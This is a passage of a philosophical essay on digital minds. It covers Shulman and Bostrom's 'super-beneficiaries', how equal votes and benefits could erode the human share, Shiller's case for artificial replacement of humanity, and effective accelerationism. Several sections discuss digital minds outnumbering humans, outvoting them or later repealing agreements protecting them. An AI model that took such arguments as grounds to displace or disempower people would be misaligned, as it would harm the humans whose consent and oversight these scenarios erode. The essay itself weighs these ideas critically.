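Another method compares the amounts at stake directly. A 1% credence in hedonism would then turn Häggström's 10⁴⁵ beings into an expected 10⁴³, far more than the eight billion people now alive. Philosophers have not agreed on how to compare values across moral theories, so moral uncertainty alone may not protect those people. A side constraint against killing avoids the problem because it does not weigh them against the hedonium.

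## Shulman and Bostrom on digital minds that gain more from resources

Few people want to turn the universe into hedonium, but many believe in equal benefits, equal votes and the freedom to have children. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom argue that these ordinary principles could also leave humans with very little if applied to digital minds that multiply quickly and get far more well-being from resources than humans do. They call minds with the second advantage "super-beneficiaries", a less pejorative term for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called "utility monsters".

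### Nine ways to get more welfare from resources

The simplest of the nine ways is copying. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program almost at once, while a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Owners might also delete minds as soon as better ones appeared. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such short-lived minds could have an especially strong claim to resources, since dying young is a great loss to a being that could have lived much longer.

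The EA Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* rightly objects that having more minds does not make each one more efficient. A thousand copies produce a thousand times the welfare of one but also need about a thousand times the hardware. Copying matters more for votes and benefits, which go to each individual.

Digital minds might also have a lower cost of living. They do not need food, medicine or physical housing, and a virtual house costs almost nothing. The size of the saving is uncertain because estimates of the energy a simulated mind needs vary widely.

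A single digital mind could keep benefiting from more resources by running faster. A person who owns ten houses can live in only one at a time, but a digital mind with ten times the hardware could think ten times faster, and so live ten subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, with costs rising roughly in proportion to speed until the hardware nears its limits.

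Designers could make a digital mind's pleasures last longer or feel more intense. Humans get bored and full, but a digital mind might enjoy its thousandth meal as much as its first. It might also feel pleasures as strong as the worst human pains. The EA Forum post replies that a mind that never tired of one pleasure might never move on to anything else. A hedonist could accept that outcome, but not someone who thinks a good life needs variety.

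If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could create minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy. A mind that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars already has what it wants, without anyone giving anything up. Some theories exclude such odd preferences, but virtual worlds could also satisfy more familiar preferences, such as those for love and knowledge, with fairly few resources. Designers might instead try to make preferences superhumanly strong. This idea is less convincing because philosophers have no agreed scale for comparing the strength of preferences in different minds.

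The last two ways are to give minds more of the goods that some theories value in themselves, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, and to change the size of the mind. A digital mind could pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. For example, much of the human brain processes detailed vision, yet blind people are no less conscious than sighted people.

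Caviola and Saad asked respondents what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that "1,000 times" is meaningful. But a mind with an ordinary capacity for welfare would still be a super-beneficiary if it needed only a hundredth of a human's resources. The median respondent also expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, so the number of digital minds may become a problem well before the capacity of individual minds does.

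### Creating super-beneficiaries and sharing with them

Whether to create super-beneficiaries is a separate question from how to treat those that already exist. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, on a person-affecting view people have a reason not to create minds that would later have stronger claims than theirs, but that reason no longer applies once the minds exist.

Those claims could be very strong even without further copying. If the resources that keep one person alive for a year would let an existing digital mind run faster and live 100 more subjective years, a person-affecting utilitarian has to compare one year lost with 100 gained.

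Even before the digital minds exist, the objection may not apply to later generations of humans. Creating digital minds, like climate policy, would change which humans are later born, and those people could not complain that the decision left them worse off, because without it they would not have existed.

Simple utilitarianism would recommend transferring resources from humans to digital minds until humans had nothing left. Utilitarians often expect redistribution to stop at some point, because a poor person's first extra dollar does more good than the thousandth. But each additional unit of resources could sustain another digital mind, which would benefit as much as the one before. If even the food that keeps a person alive would do more good as electricity for digital minds, everything else the person has would also do more good if it went to them.

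Shulman and Bostrom do not endorse that result. They find it more plausible that people who are unsure about population ethics should set something aside for existing humans, even if they think super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of it.

### How equal treatment could use up the human share

Humans could lose most of their resources even if their government isn't utilitarian and no one seizes their property. A hypothetical country of 100 million people spends $3 trillion a year on an equal basic income of $30,000 each. A human needs $10,000 a year to survive, and a digital mind needs $100. One million digital minds become citizens, and their number doubles every month.

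| Month | Digital citizens | Annual stipend | Human share of votes and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $29,700 | 99% |
| 6 | 64 million | $18,300 | 61% |
| 7 | 128 million | $13,200 | 44% |
| 8 | 256 million | $8,400 | 28% |
| 12 | 4.1 billion | $715 | 2.4% |
| 15 | 33 billion | $91 | 0.3% |

Humans lose their majority in month 7, and by month 8 they can no longer live on the stipend. Doubling the budget would delay the shortfall by about a month. People with savings or wages could support themselves longer, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition from cheap digital workers could push wages below what a human needs to survive.

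The EA Forum post points out that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people additional benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. The government could similarly pay each human $10,000 and each digital mind $100. This would delay the crisis by seven months, but the total would still exceed the budget by month 15. Only a limit on copying or on the benefits that copies receive would prevent that.

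Paying whoever gains most would be worse for humans. The $10,000 that keeps one person alive for a year could keep 100 digital minds alive for as long, so the government would fund every digital mind before it paid any human.

Equal voting creates a similar problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. A digital majority could then lawfully change taxes and property rights. But the fastest copiers may not be the minds that enjoy life most or use resources best. Diluting human votes could therefore transfer resources from humans to beings that get less welfare from them, and a better-use argument would not support that transfer.

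The problem also does not depend on digital minds having feelings. The philosopher John Rawls held that people are equal citizens if they have, to a minimum degree, a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue their own view of a good life. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI could in principle have both capacities without being able to feel anything. On this account, a being with ten times the minimum capacity is still one equal citizen, so a single super-beneficiary gets no special claim. But a billion copies of an ordinary mind would count as a billion equal citizens.

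Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would do if humans could reproduce this way. If anyone could put garden waste into a machine and produce a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births. They might require parents to deposit enough money to support each child, or issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might make each person share one vote with all their duplicates.

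In the example above, sharing votes would keep the digital minds at one million votes and humans at 99% of the total, but by month 15 each digital citizen would have about 1/33,000 of a vote. This seems reasonable for copies made yesterday, which would think almost identically, but it is much harder to defend after the copies have lived separate lives for 20 years and come to disagree. Limiting copying in advance avoids taking votes from individuals who already exist.

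### What humans could do with 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: (A) gives all resources to humans, (B) gives all resources to super-beneficiaries, and (C) gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that humans might find C at least 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make total resources so large. Both sides would then do well to accept a lower chance of the policy they most prefer in exchange for a higher chance of C.

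The human share would be enormous by present standards. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the world now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so

0.0001 × 3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 billion.

Humans would have about two billion times as much energy as they use today. With eight billion people, each person would have about a quarter of the energy the whole world uses now. Using all of this energy on Earth would quickly make the planet uninhabitable, because it is more than 200,000 times what Earth receives in sunlight.

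The EA Forum post correctly objects that Shulman and Bostrom give no calculation for the 90% figure. One way to test it is to assume that people gain equally from each doubling of their energy supply. Going from present use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, and going to 0.01% of that output takes about 31, so C provides 70% of the possible gain. If the total includes 20 billion galaxies with 10¹¹ Sun-like stars each, the figures are 115 and 102 doublings, and C provides 88%. The 90% estimate is therefore reasonable on a cosmic scale. It would be far too high if humans could upload themselves and turn more energy directly into more life, as digital minds could.

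The effect on humans also depends on what the 0.01% consists of. Earth has about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and receives 0.00000005% of the Sun's light, so humans could keep the entire planet and its sunlight within their share without losing anything they now hold. But applying the same percentages to Earth alone would dispossess people on a huge scale, leaving eight billion of them to live on 0.01% of its land, with less than two square metres each.

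A proposal in population ethics reaches a similar division by treating humans and super-beneficiaries as two groups, and giving less weight to additional welfare in a group that already has a lot. Suppose super-beneficiaries are *k* times as efficient as humans, humans receive a share *x*, and the value of each group's welfare is its square root. The best division maximises

√*x* + √(*k*(1 − *x*)),

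which gives *x* = 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 10,000, humans receive almost exactly 0.01%. With logarithms instead of square roots, they receive half, however efficient the others are.

This supports keeping some humans, but the size of their share depends heavily on which function is used, and nobody knows how to settle that. It also depends on how one counts groups. If the digital minds formed ten equally efficient groups, the human share under the logarithmic version would fall from a half to one eleventh. Digital minds could then increase their share by dividing into more groups, just as they could gain votes by making more copies.

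### Whether the compromise would last

Shulman and Bostrom say it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to make sure that neither later harms the other. Humans can set the terms before digital minds exist, but might afterwards be a small, slow-thinking minority. An agreement that relied only on bargaining power would favour humans at first, then stop protecting them once the digital minds became stronger.

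The digital minds' speed makes this especially difficult. Suppose they live 1,000 subjective years per calendar year and have a 0.1% chance of repealing the human share in each subjective year. The share then has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving one calendar year. For it to have an even chance of surviving 1,000 calendar years, the risk would have to be less than one in a million per subjective year.

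The risk might be far lower than this if the minds firmly supported the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and who design their successors to do the same. The agreement would also need limits on copying, or a few minds that opposed it could multiply until they outvoted the rest. Breaking the agreement would give the digital minds only 0.01% more resources, which would barely tempt most people, though a strict utilitarian would still want them.

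### Whether it is fair to design minds that accept it

Creating minds that favour an arrangement made for someone else's benefit may seem unfair. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers could train AIs to express a preference for servitude or to deny having morally important feelings, whether or not this is true. Consent obtained this way would be poor evidence that the AIs were treated fairly.

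Shulman and Bostrom propose judging such plans by two principles of non-discrimination. Under these principles, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Many people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to make the child more obedient, so the principles seem to count against doing something similar to a digital mind.

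But Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Parents can let a human embryo develop naturally, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have desires that conflict with the implanted one, such as a wish for independence that makes it feel guilty. Designers might be able to build a digital mind without this conflict.

The first difference shows that designers cannot avoid choosing a mind's preferences, but it does not justify every choice, because what the mind gives up also matters. A mind designed to enjoy servitude loses control over its whole life, while one designed to respect the human share can do what it likes with the other 99.99% of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare the arrangement to supporting elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Most people who pay for these did not choose to, but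 few consider this oppression.

In Rawls's account, equal citizens must be able to revise their view of a good life. Engineers would remove part of this ability if they made digital minds unable to reconsider their support for humans. Leaving the minds free to reconsider would be fairer but less secure, because they might eventually decide to end the agreement. Humans would then have to rely partly on the agreement being one that free minds would keep.

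### Agar's argument against creating them

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would avoid these problems by not creating such beings. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar 2012) discusses "post-persons", who have a higher moral status than ordinary people. Shulman and Bostrom call them "super-patients". Unlike super-beneficiaries, who gain more from a resource, super-patients have interests that count for more even when they gain the same amount.

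Agar argues that post-persons are possible because there are already at least three levels of moral status, one each for rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. He thinks there is probably a fourth, since mental abilities could rise far beyond the human level. This is a weak generalisation from three cases, and it relies on a ranking made by persons, who are the top group. Many philosophers think that all persons are moral equals, regardless of their mental abilities.

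Agar expects that post-persons, if they existed, could rightly sacrifice humans for their own benefit, much as people use monkeys in medical experiments. He assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as humans deserved. People could complain about the earlier decision to create beings entitled to demand these sacrifices, but not about the sacrifices themselves. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that people should avoid creating beings with such needs.

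Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that the comparison with monkeys is misleading, because people often mistreat animals while Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat humans. Morality might require post-persons to compensate humans so generously that nobody ended up worse off. Douglas also imagines a god deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. People would make the animals' lives worse, but creating them would not obviously be wrong, because many would have rich lives of their own.

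Another reply, *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, argues that humans have a reason to prevent morally enhanced beings from existing only if those beings would cause morally impermissible harm, which they would be unlikely to do. This condition seems too strict. Parents who can barely feed five children have a good reason not to have a sixth, even though the sixth would do nothing wrong by eating. Agar can similarly say that people may refuse to create beings whose legitimate needs would be ruinous to them.

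Douglas's example is a bigger problem for Agar's argument, at least for anyone who thinks there is a reason to create good lives. But it does not show that humans must accept the loss themselves, because the god in the example gives up nothing and the animals have no say. Agar's argument also would not protect humans if post-persons came into existence anyway, since it provides no objection to what they would then take.

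### Duties to create them

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, accepts that a utilitarian may have some duty to create super-beneficiaries, since they would add so much pleasure to the world. On a Kantian view there is probably no such duty, because duties concern beings who exist or will exist. Conklin thinks any such duty is overridden because building ever more AIs would use up scarce metals, pollute the environment and worsen climate change, which would threaten the AIs as well as humans. Conklin compares this to the argument that people should have fewer children until the climate is safe.

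Scarcity is a good reason not to fill the Earth with data centres, but a weaker reason never to create super-beneficiaries. A small number would use few materials, and later ones could run on hardware made from asteroids. If digital minds needed fewer resources than humans for equally good lives, scarcity might even be a reason to create them instead of more humans.

A duty to create such minds is a problem for non-utilitarians too. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider the common view that humans matter more than other animals because of their reason, social lives, emotional depth and appreciation of beauty. If future beings surpassed humans in all of these, their interests might take priority for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that people might then have a duty to create them, "after which we can bow out".

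Shulman and Bostrom do not say whether to accept this conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it. Someone can reject the conclusion and still think that reason and emotional depth matter. These qualities may explain why people deserve respect without creating a duty to produce as much reason and emotional depth as possible, just as valuing friendship does not oblige anyone to make as many friends as they can. Even if there were a duty to create superior beings, showing that humans should make way for them would require a further argument.

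## Shiller's case for letting humanity die out and be replaced

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, starts from a duty most people already accept, which is not to ruin the world for future generations. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this duty also has reason to let humanity die out and be replaced by artificial successors. The argument does not depend on utilitarianism or on anyone's superior moral status.

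### The premises and the thesis

The argument has four main premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and whatever free will humans have.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build these minds without human vices and frailties.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
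4. Resources are finite, and those that now sustain humans would do more good if they sustained artificial creatures.

Shiller concludes that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the resources to them. This is the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted, though he sketches some support. He argues that engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so they may eventually build an artificial brain that behaves like ours, and it would then be hard to deny that it has experiences. Crane's objection that a simulation is not a copy applies here. Shiller adds that evolution shaped humans for survival rather than happiness, so people age, crave things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly.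 Designers could leave out these flaws. This assumes that the designers care whether the creatures have good lives, but a company might prefer minds that work hard and sell well.

The fourth premise is essential. Without it, people could create artificial creatures and go on having children of their own.

Shiller also draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. By the same reasoning, parents should choose an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life. Like Moravec, Shiller thinks of the successors as offspring. But he prefers his own principle to Savulescu's because his counts the benefit to every later generation, and a lasting utopia would go on producing benefits.

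### From not harming to benefiting

Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by causing severe global warming, even if many of the victims would never have existed without the pollution. Shiller calls the general rule the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: people should not improve their own lives by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if doing so changes who is born.

Someone might accept this rule but deny that we must also make the future better, perhaps because they think doing harm is worse than allowing people to be worse off. Shiller doubts this distinction and suspects that it seems plausible mainly because people who do harm often intend it. Polluters, however, usually foresee the harm without intending it.

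Suppose one policy leads to a population with well-being of 5 each, and another leads to different people with well-being of 8 each. If choosing the first policy is wrong, the reason must be that the second population would have been better off. The wrong cannot be explained by saying that lowering someone's well-being is worse than failing to raise it, because the first policy lowers nobody from 8 to 5. By the same reasoning, people should prefer an artificial population at 20 to a human one at 8.

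Shiller adds that almost every major policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future. If only the bad effects counted, nearly every such policy would be wrong.

These arguments are good, but they leave out the possibility that we owe future generations decent lives rather than the best possible ones. If a decent life requires a 7, it is wrong to choose the population at 5 but permissible to choose the humans at 8 over the artificial creatures at 20. Good effects can still offset bad ones, provided that people end up above the threshold. Defenders of this view must say where the threshold lies, which is difficult. But many people already judge parents this way, expecting them to give a child a good start without blaming them for failing to have the happiest child possible.

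### Three objections and replies

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes human lives better, since achievements mean more when people struggle for them. He replies that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and points out that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate solvency later. He adds that if some failings do improve a life, designers can include them in our successors, even gambling problems and neurotic insecurity about love.

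A second objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks starting afresh will probably be easier, because human bodies are hard to repair and genes interact with the environment in complicated ways. Even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. That point is much weaker if people could live as software, since a digital human might need no more energy than an artificial creature of similar complexity.

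The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, who have mostly the same goals and physiology as one another. He adds that humans have greatly reduced natural diversity, and he doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. He suggests that if preserving the species matters, we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

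Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever recognise them, insist that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could recognise artificial minds, but warns that anyone who relies on this doubt may have to reconsider if the science improves.

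### Dietrich's moral case for extinction

Ten years before Shiller, the philosopher Eric Dietrich also recommended human extinction in *After The Humans Are Gone*, but his reason was the harm humans do, not the resources they use. He compares humans to an asteroid, citing the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that at the current rate of destruction half of all species will be extinct within a century. He also argues that evolution is largely responsible for some of our worst behaviour, including rape and child abuse, so education will not cure it. He proposes building machines called "Homo sapiens 2.0", which would have only our good qualities, and then making our "exit, stage left".

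Dietrich worries that such machines might be dull. If they received science ready-made, with no history of myth and mystery, they might feel no awe and create no art. He answers that philosophical problems such as consciousness would puzzle them as much as they puzzle us, and that puzzlement can turn into wonder.

A more serious problem is that an evolved tendency need not be permanent. Murder rates differ widely between countries and have fallen a lot in some of them, which genes cannot easily explain. If the machines were as kind and capable as Dietrich hopes, they could also help humans behave better without humans having to die out.

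The two philosophers also disagree about the rest of nature. Dietrich wants the machines to leave other species in peace. Shiller writes in a footnote that he finds a stronger thesis about as plausible as his own, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures. This would end the suffering of wild animals, but they could not consent to it.

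### When some people refuse

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways for humanity to die out. Instead, one generation could have artificial offspring rather than biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He says that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have natural children. He does not say whether replacement is a duty, only that it is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

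Gradual decline would take centuries. If couples had one child on average, the population would halve each generation. Torres notes that a species needs a minimum population to survive, which for humans may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000. Eight billion people would need 18 halvings to fall below the higher figure, or about 540 years if a generation lasts 30 years. Each generation would have to agree to the plan.

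Some people would surely refuse. If 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, had three children per couple and their descendants did the same, the population would pass eight billion again within 12 generations. Those who agreed to the plan would leave no human descendants, so later generations would all descend from the refusers and might well share their attitudes. Voluntary extinction therefore requires almost everyone in every generation to agree.

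Keeping a token number of humans would not solve this. The 80 million refusers are 2,000 times as many as the 40,000 people who might be enough to preserve the species. Reducing them to 40,000 would mean preventing most of them from having children, which would violate their right to reproductive autonomy.

If Shiller's limits hold, humanity would probably shrink and live beside a large artificial population rather than die out. People willing to be replaced could leave their own property to the successors, while those who refused kept theirs. Shared property is more difficult. *Eigenism* argues that the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that turns electricity into intense euphoria, because public officials hold such things in trust for the community. On this view, even a large majority that favoured replacement could not simply give away parks that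 the refusers also use.

Economic pressure could also make the choice less free. *Eigenism* warns that replacement might happen without violence, as people stand by while market forces erode human influence. If the successors used their inheritance to buy most of the world's farmland, food might become so expensive that the refusers could not afford children. Even if every sale were voluntary, the refusers would lose the choice that Shiller wants to leave them, and if they could no longer feed themselves, they would have been dispossessed.

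### What the last generation would lose

The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the harm to existing people is comparatively small. Shiller thinks it could be, because the last humans would have the company of one another and of their artificial offspring.

Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, explains why the cost might be higher. He divides the well-being of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, into two parts:

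*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

Here *p*ᵢ stands for private goods that people produce and enjoy in their own time, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for shared goods that depend on later generations continuing their projects. A cancer researcher's work, for example, matters more if somebody later uses it. If a generation has 8 units of private goods and would have had 4 of shared goods, it loses a third of its well-being by being the last, even if everyone lives out their life in comfort.

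Handfield points out that some generation has to suffer this loss eventually, because no species lasts forever. He also thinks what matters is cultural continuity, not biological descent. If artificial successors continued the cancer research, or whatever projects still made sense to them, the last humans might lose little.

The legal philosopher John Danaher develops this possibility in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He begins with two thought experiments from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In one, you know you will live a normal life but everyone else will die in a catastrophe 30 days after your death. In the other, all humans become infertile. Scheffler expects either discovery to make much of what we do seem less worthwhile, which suggests our lives get some of their meaning from the people who will come after us.

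Danaher argues that those who come after us need not be human. He repeats the first thought experiment with artificial successors who share many of our hopes and values, and finds the prospect of their destruction similarly distressing. He adds that they might continue our projects more reliably than biological children, since they could be less prone to disease, live much longer and travel between stars. He concludes that we have a reason to create them, because doing so would make our own lives more meaningful.

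Danaher says that humanity could pursue biological and artificial offspring at once, and explicitly does not propose ending biological reproduction. If the aim is to make sure that somebody continues our projects, pursuing both is safer than relying on one, so this is not a reason to stop having children.

Shiller's argument also requires successors who are not drastically different from us, because otherwise they might not care about our projects. But he answers the objection from diversity by saying they would be far more varied than humans, and the more varied they are, the less likely they are to want to finish the projects the last humans started.

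### Dying out and being extinct

Torres distinguishes between "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, and "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether being extinct is also bad.

On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is an additional loss, but on what Torres calls equivalence views, it is not. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone eliminates humanity's whole future. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them oppose killing anyone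 to bring about extinction.

An equivalence theorist has no objection to Shiller's plan if it is painless and voluntary, but the reason to carry it out has to come from the good lives that would follow. So letting humanity die out, which Sidgwick called a crime, might not be one if artificial creatures took our place, since a total utilitarian would lose nothing by exchanging human happiness for a larger amount of artificial happiness. Someone who values human friendship and jokes might still regret the exchange. Benatar, who thinks birth is a harm, could welcome the end of humanity and still object to creating successors who can suffer.

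### Is Earth the scarce resource?

Shiller writes about Earth's resources, but artificial successors may not need to live on Earth. Danaher expects them to manage without air or water and to tolerate radiation, so they could settle where humans cannot. If they could use the rest of the Sun's light, adding Earth's tiny share would hardly be the great improvement that the Future Beneficence Principle requires.

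Shiller could reply that Earth's resources will be scarce until the creatures have industry in space. But extinction is permanent and would outlast that shortage. Dying out would also be slow. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that machines could dismantle Mercury in 31 years. Even if that took ten times as long, the machines would finish well before humanity's population had halved 18 times.

### Whether the principle asks too much

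Critics of utilitarianism often complain, as *Eigenism* does, that it would require people to give up their wealth, their marriages and their deepest commitments whenever strangers would benefit slightly more. The Future Beneficence Principle seems to avoid this problem because it requires only comparatively small sacrifices. But a sacrifice could be small compared with our present well-being or compared with the benefit. On the second reading, almost any sacrifice is comparatively small if the benefit is a utopia that never ends.

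The principle would also apply to the successors, who would have the same reason to die out once they could design creatures with much better lives than their own. The same would be true of each improved model after them. Shiller could accept this, since designers might make creatures that do not mind being replaced. But a utopia whose inhabitants must keep being replaced by better ones is less attractive than the permanent one he describes.

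### Whether human continuity matters

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, claim that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve humanity. They would consider artificial successors only if extinction were imminent and irreversible. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper, describes their view as a new variation on earlier suggestions by Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

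Torres objects to Lavazza and Vilaça's paper as an exploration of "digital eugenics". Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replies that he and Lavazza never proposed replacing humanity or doing away with biology. He is right, because preparing for the possibility of human extinction is different from proposing it. But their account of human value does not clearly favour humans over Shiller's creatures, which would also be sentient, conscious and rational.

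*Eigenism* tries to measure continuity directly. It recommends that a community maximise the sum of *c* × *w*, where *w* is each being's well-being and *c* is the share of the community's memories, relationships and projects that the being carries. Beings that carry the same piece divide the credit for it, so a hundred trillion identical AIs would count for no more than one. This is a good defence against replacing humanity with vast numbers of barely contented AIs.

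The formula is less effective against Shiller's argument, because his successors have excellent lives. Suppose that humans carry the community's whole pattern and have well-being of 1 each, for a total of 1. If the successors preserved only 2% of the pattern but had well-being of 60 each, their total would be 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, so replacement would score higher. The formula favours keeping humans only if the successors are either not much happier than us or almost completely unconnected to us.

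A simpler argument is that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, as Scheffler says in a passage Torres quotes. Parents who love their daughter would not exchange her for a happier child, and they need not think she is better than other children. People can value humanity in the same way and want it to continue. Shiller compares attachment to one's own species to racial and sexual bias, as do other defenders of AI succession. The comparison would be fair if people used their attachment to justify mistreating artificial minds, but it is much less convincing when they only want to go on having children.

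### What a case for force would need

Shiller's argument supports voluntary replacement because he tells the people who hold the resources what would be good to do with their property and their power to have children, and leaves the decision to them. To justify taking the resources, someone would have to add that others may enforce replacement, and that a large enough benefit overrides people's rights to their lives, food and families.

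The Future Beneficence Principle does not clearly exclude this addition. Killing eight billion people with an average of 40 years left would destroy 320 billion years of life. If replacing them added the equivalent of 10 billion good years annually, the successors would make up the loss in 32 years, and every year after that would be a net gain. On the looser reading of "comparatively low cost", even this killing could qualify. Shiller rejects force, but his principle does not supply the reason. To rule out force however long the utopia lasts, he would have to treat consent as a side constraint rather than as one more factor to weigh.

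## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

Shiller wants humanity to make way for artificial creatures because they would have better lives. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) instead argue that nature favours whatever captures and uses the most energy, and that people should therefore help civilisation grow as fast as possible, whether or not its later members are biological.

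### Land, Verdon and Andreessen

The British philosopher Nick Land developed an earlier form of accelerationism in the 1990s. Mind Matters (2026), a news site hostile to his ideas, quotes a summary that describes Land as welcoming the growth of technology and capital towards a singularity free of human values, and as seeing democratic restraints as obstacles. Land's essay *Meltdown* predicts that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Like Moravec's predictions, this statement does not justify the outcome it forecasts.

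Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist then at Google, took up the theme in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He and his collaborators set out the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon now runs Extropic, a company that designs AI chips.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped make e/acc famous. He called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) gives Land the same title, but its vision is far more human. It imagines 50 billion people settling other planets, as Jones (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*.

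### How the argument goes

*Notes* begins with free energy, which is energy that can still do work. Petrol contains plenty of it, while the warm air left after an engine burns the petrol contains very little. Verdon argues that matter tends to take forms that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this, and so do the copies they make of themselves. Intelligence helps them find sources of energy they would otherwise miss.

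Companies and states are "meta-organisms" in this scheme, and compete for resources much as animals do. Verdon calls capitalism a form of intelligence because competition directs resources to the organisations most useful to civilisation. He prefers markets to central control partly because of the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Regulation that makes companies more alike would therefore slow progress.

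Verdon concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the growth of civilisations that capture more and more free energy. Since most free energy lies beyond the solar system, he thinks minds will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach it. E/acc therefore has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The argument changes its measure of success. In the part about physics, successful matter turns free energy into entropy, but the civilisations Verdon recommends turn it into "utility". The two can differ, since a forest fire produces a lot of entropy but is useful to almost no one.

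Markets don't reward the use of energy for its own sake either. An airline that carries the same passengers on half the fuel makes more money. Cheaper tickets might then lead to more flights and more fuel use overall, but only because people want to travel.

### What England's physics shows

For the claim about matter, Verdon cites the physicist Jeremy England. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, builds on an equation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. It applies to particles that exchange heat with surroundings at temperature *T* while an outside force, such as light, pushes on them. If a sequence of movements releases heat Δ*Q*, then

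probability of the sequence / probability of its reverse = exp(Δ*Q* / *kT*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the outside force also runs backwards in the reverse case. A sequence that releases 10*kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so changes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo.

England proposes that such changes can build up, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. A clump of particles that absorbs energy well from a particular source may gain enough to rearrange itself in a way that ordinary jostling would rarely allow. If it then loses the energy as heat, it cannot easily return to its earlier arrangement. After many such changes, the clump may look designed to absorb energy from that source.

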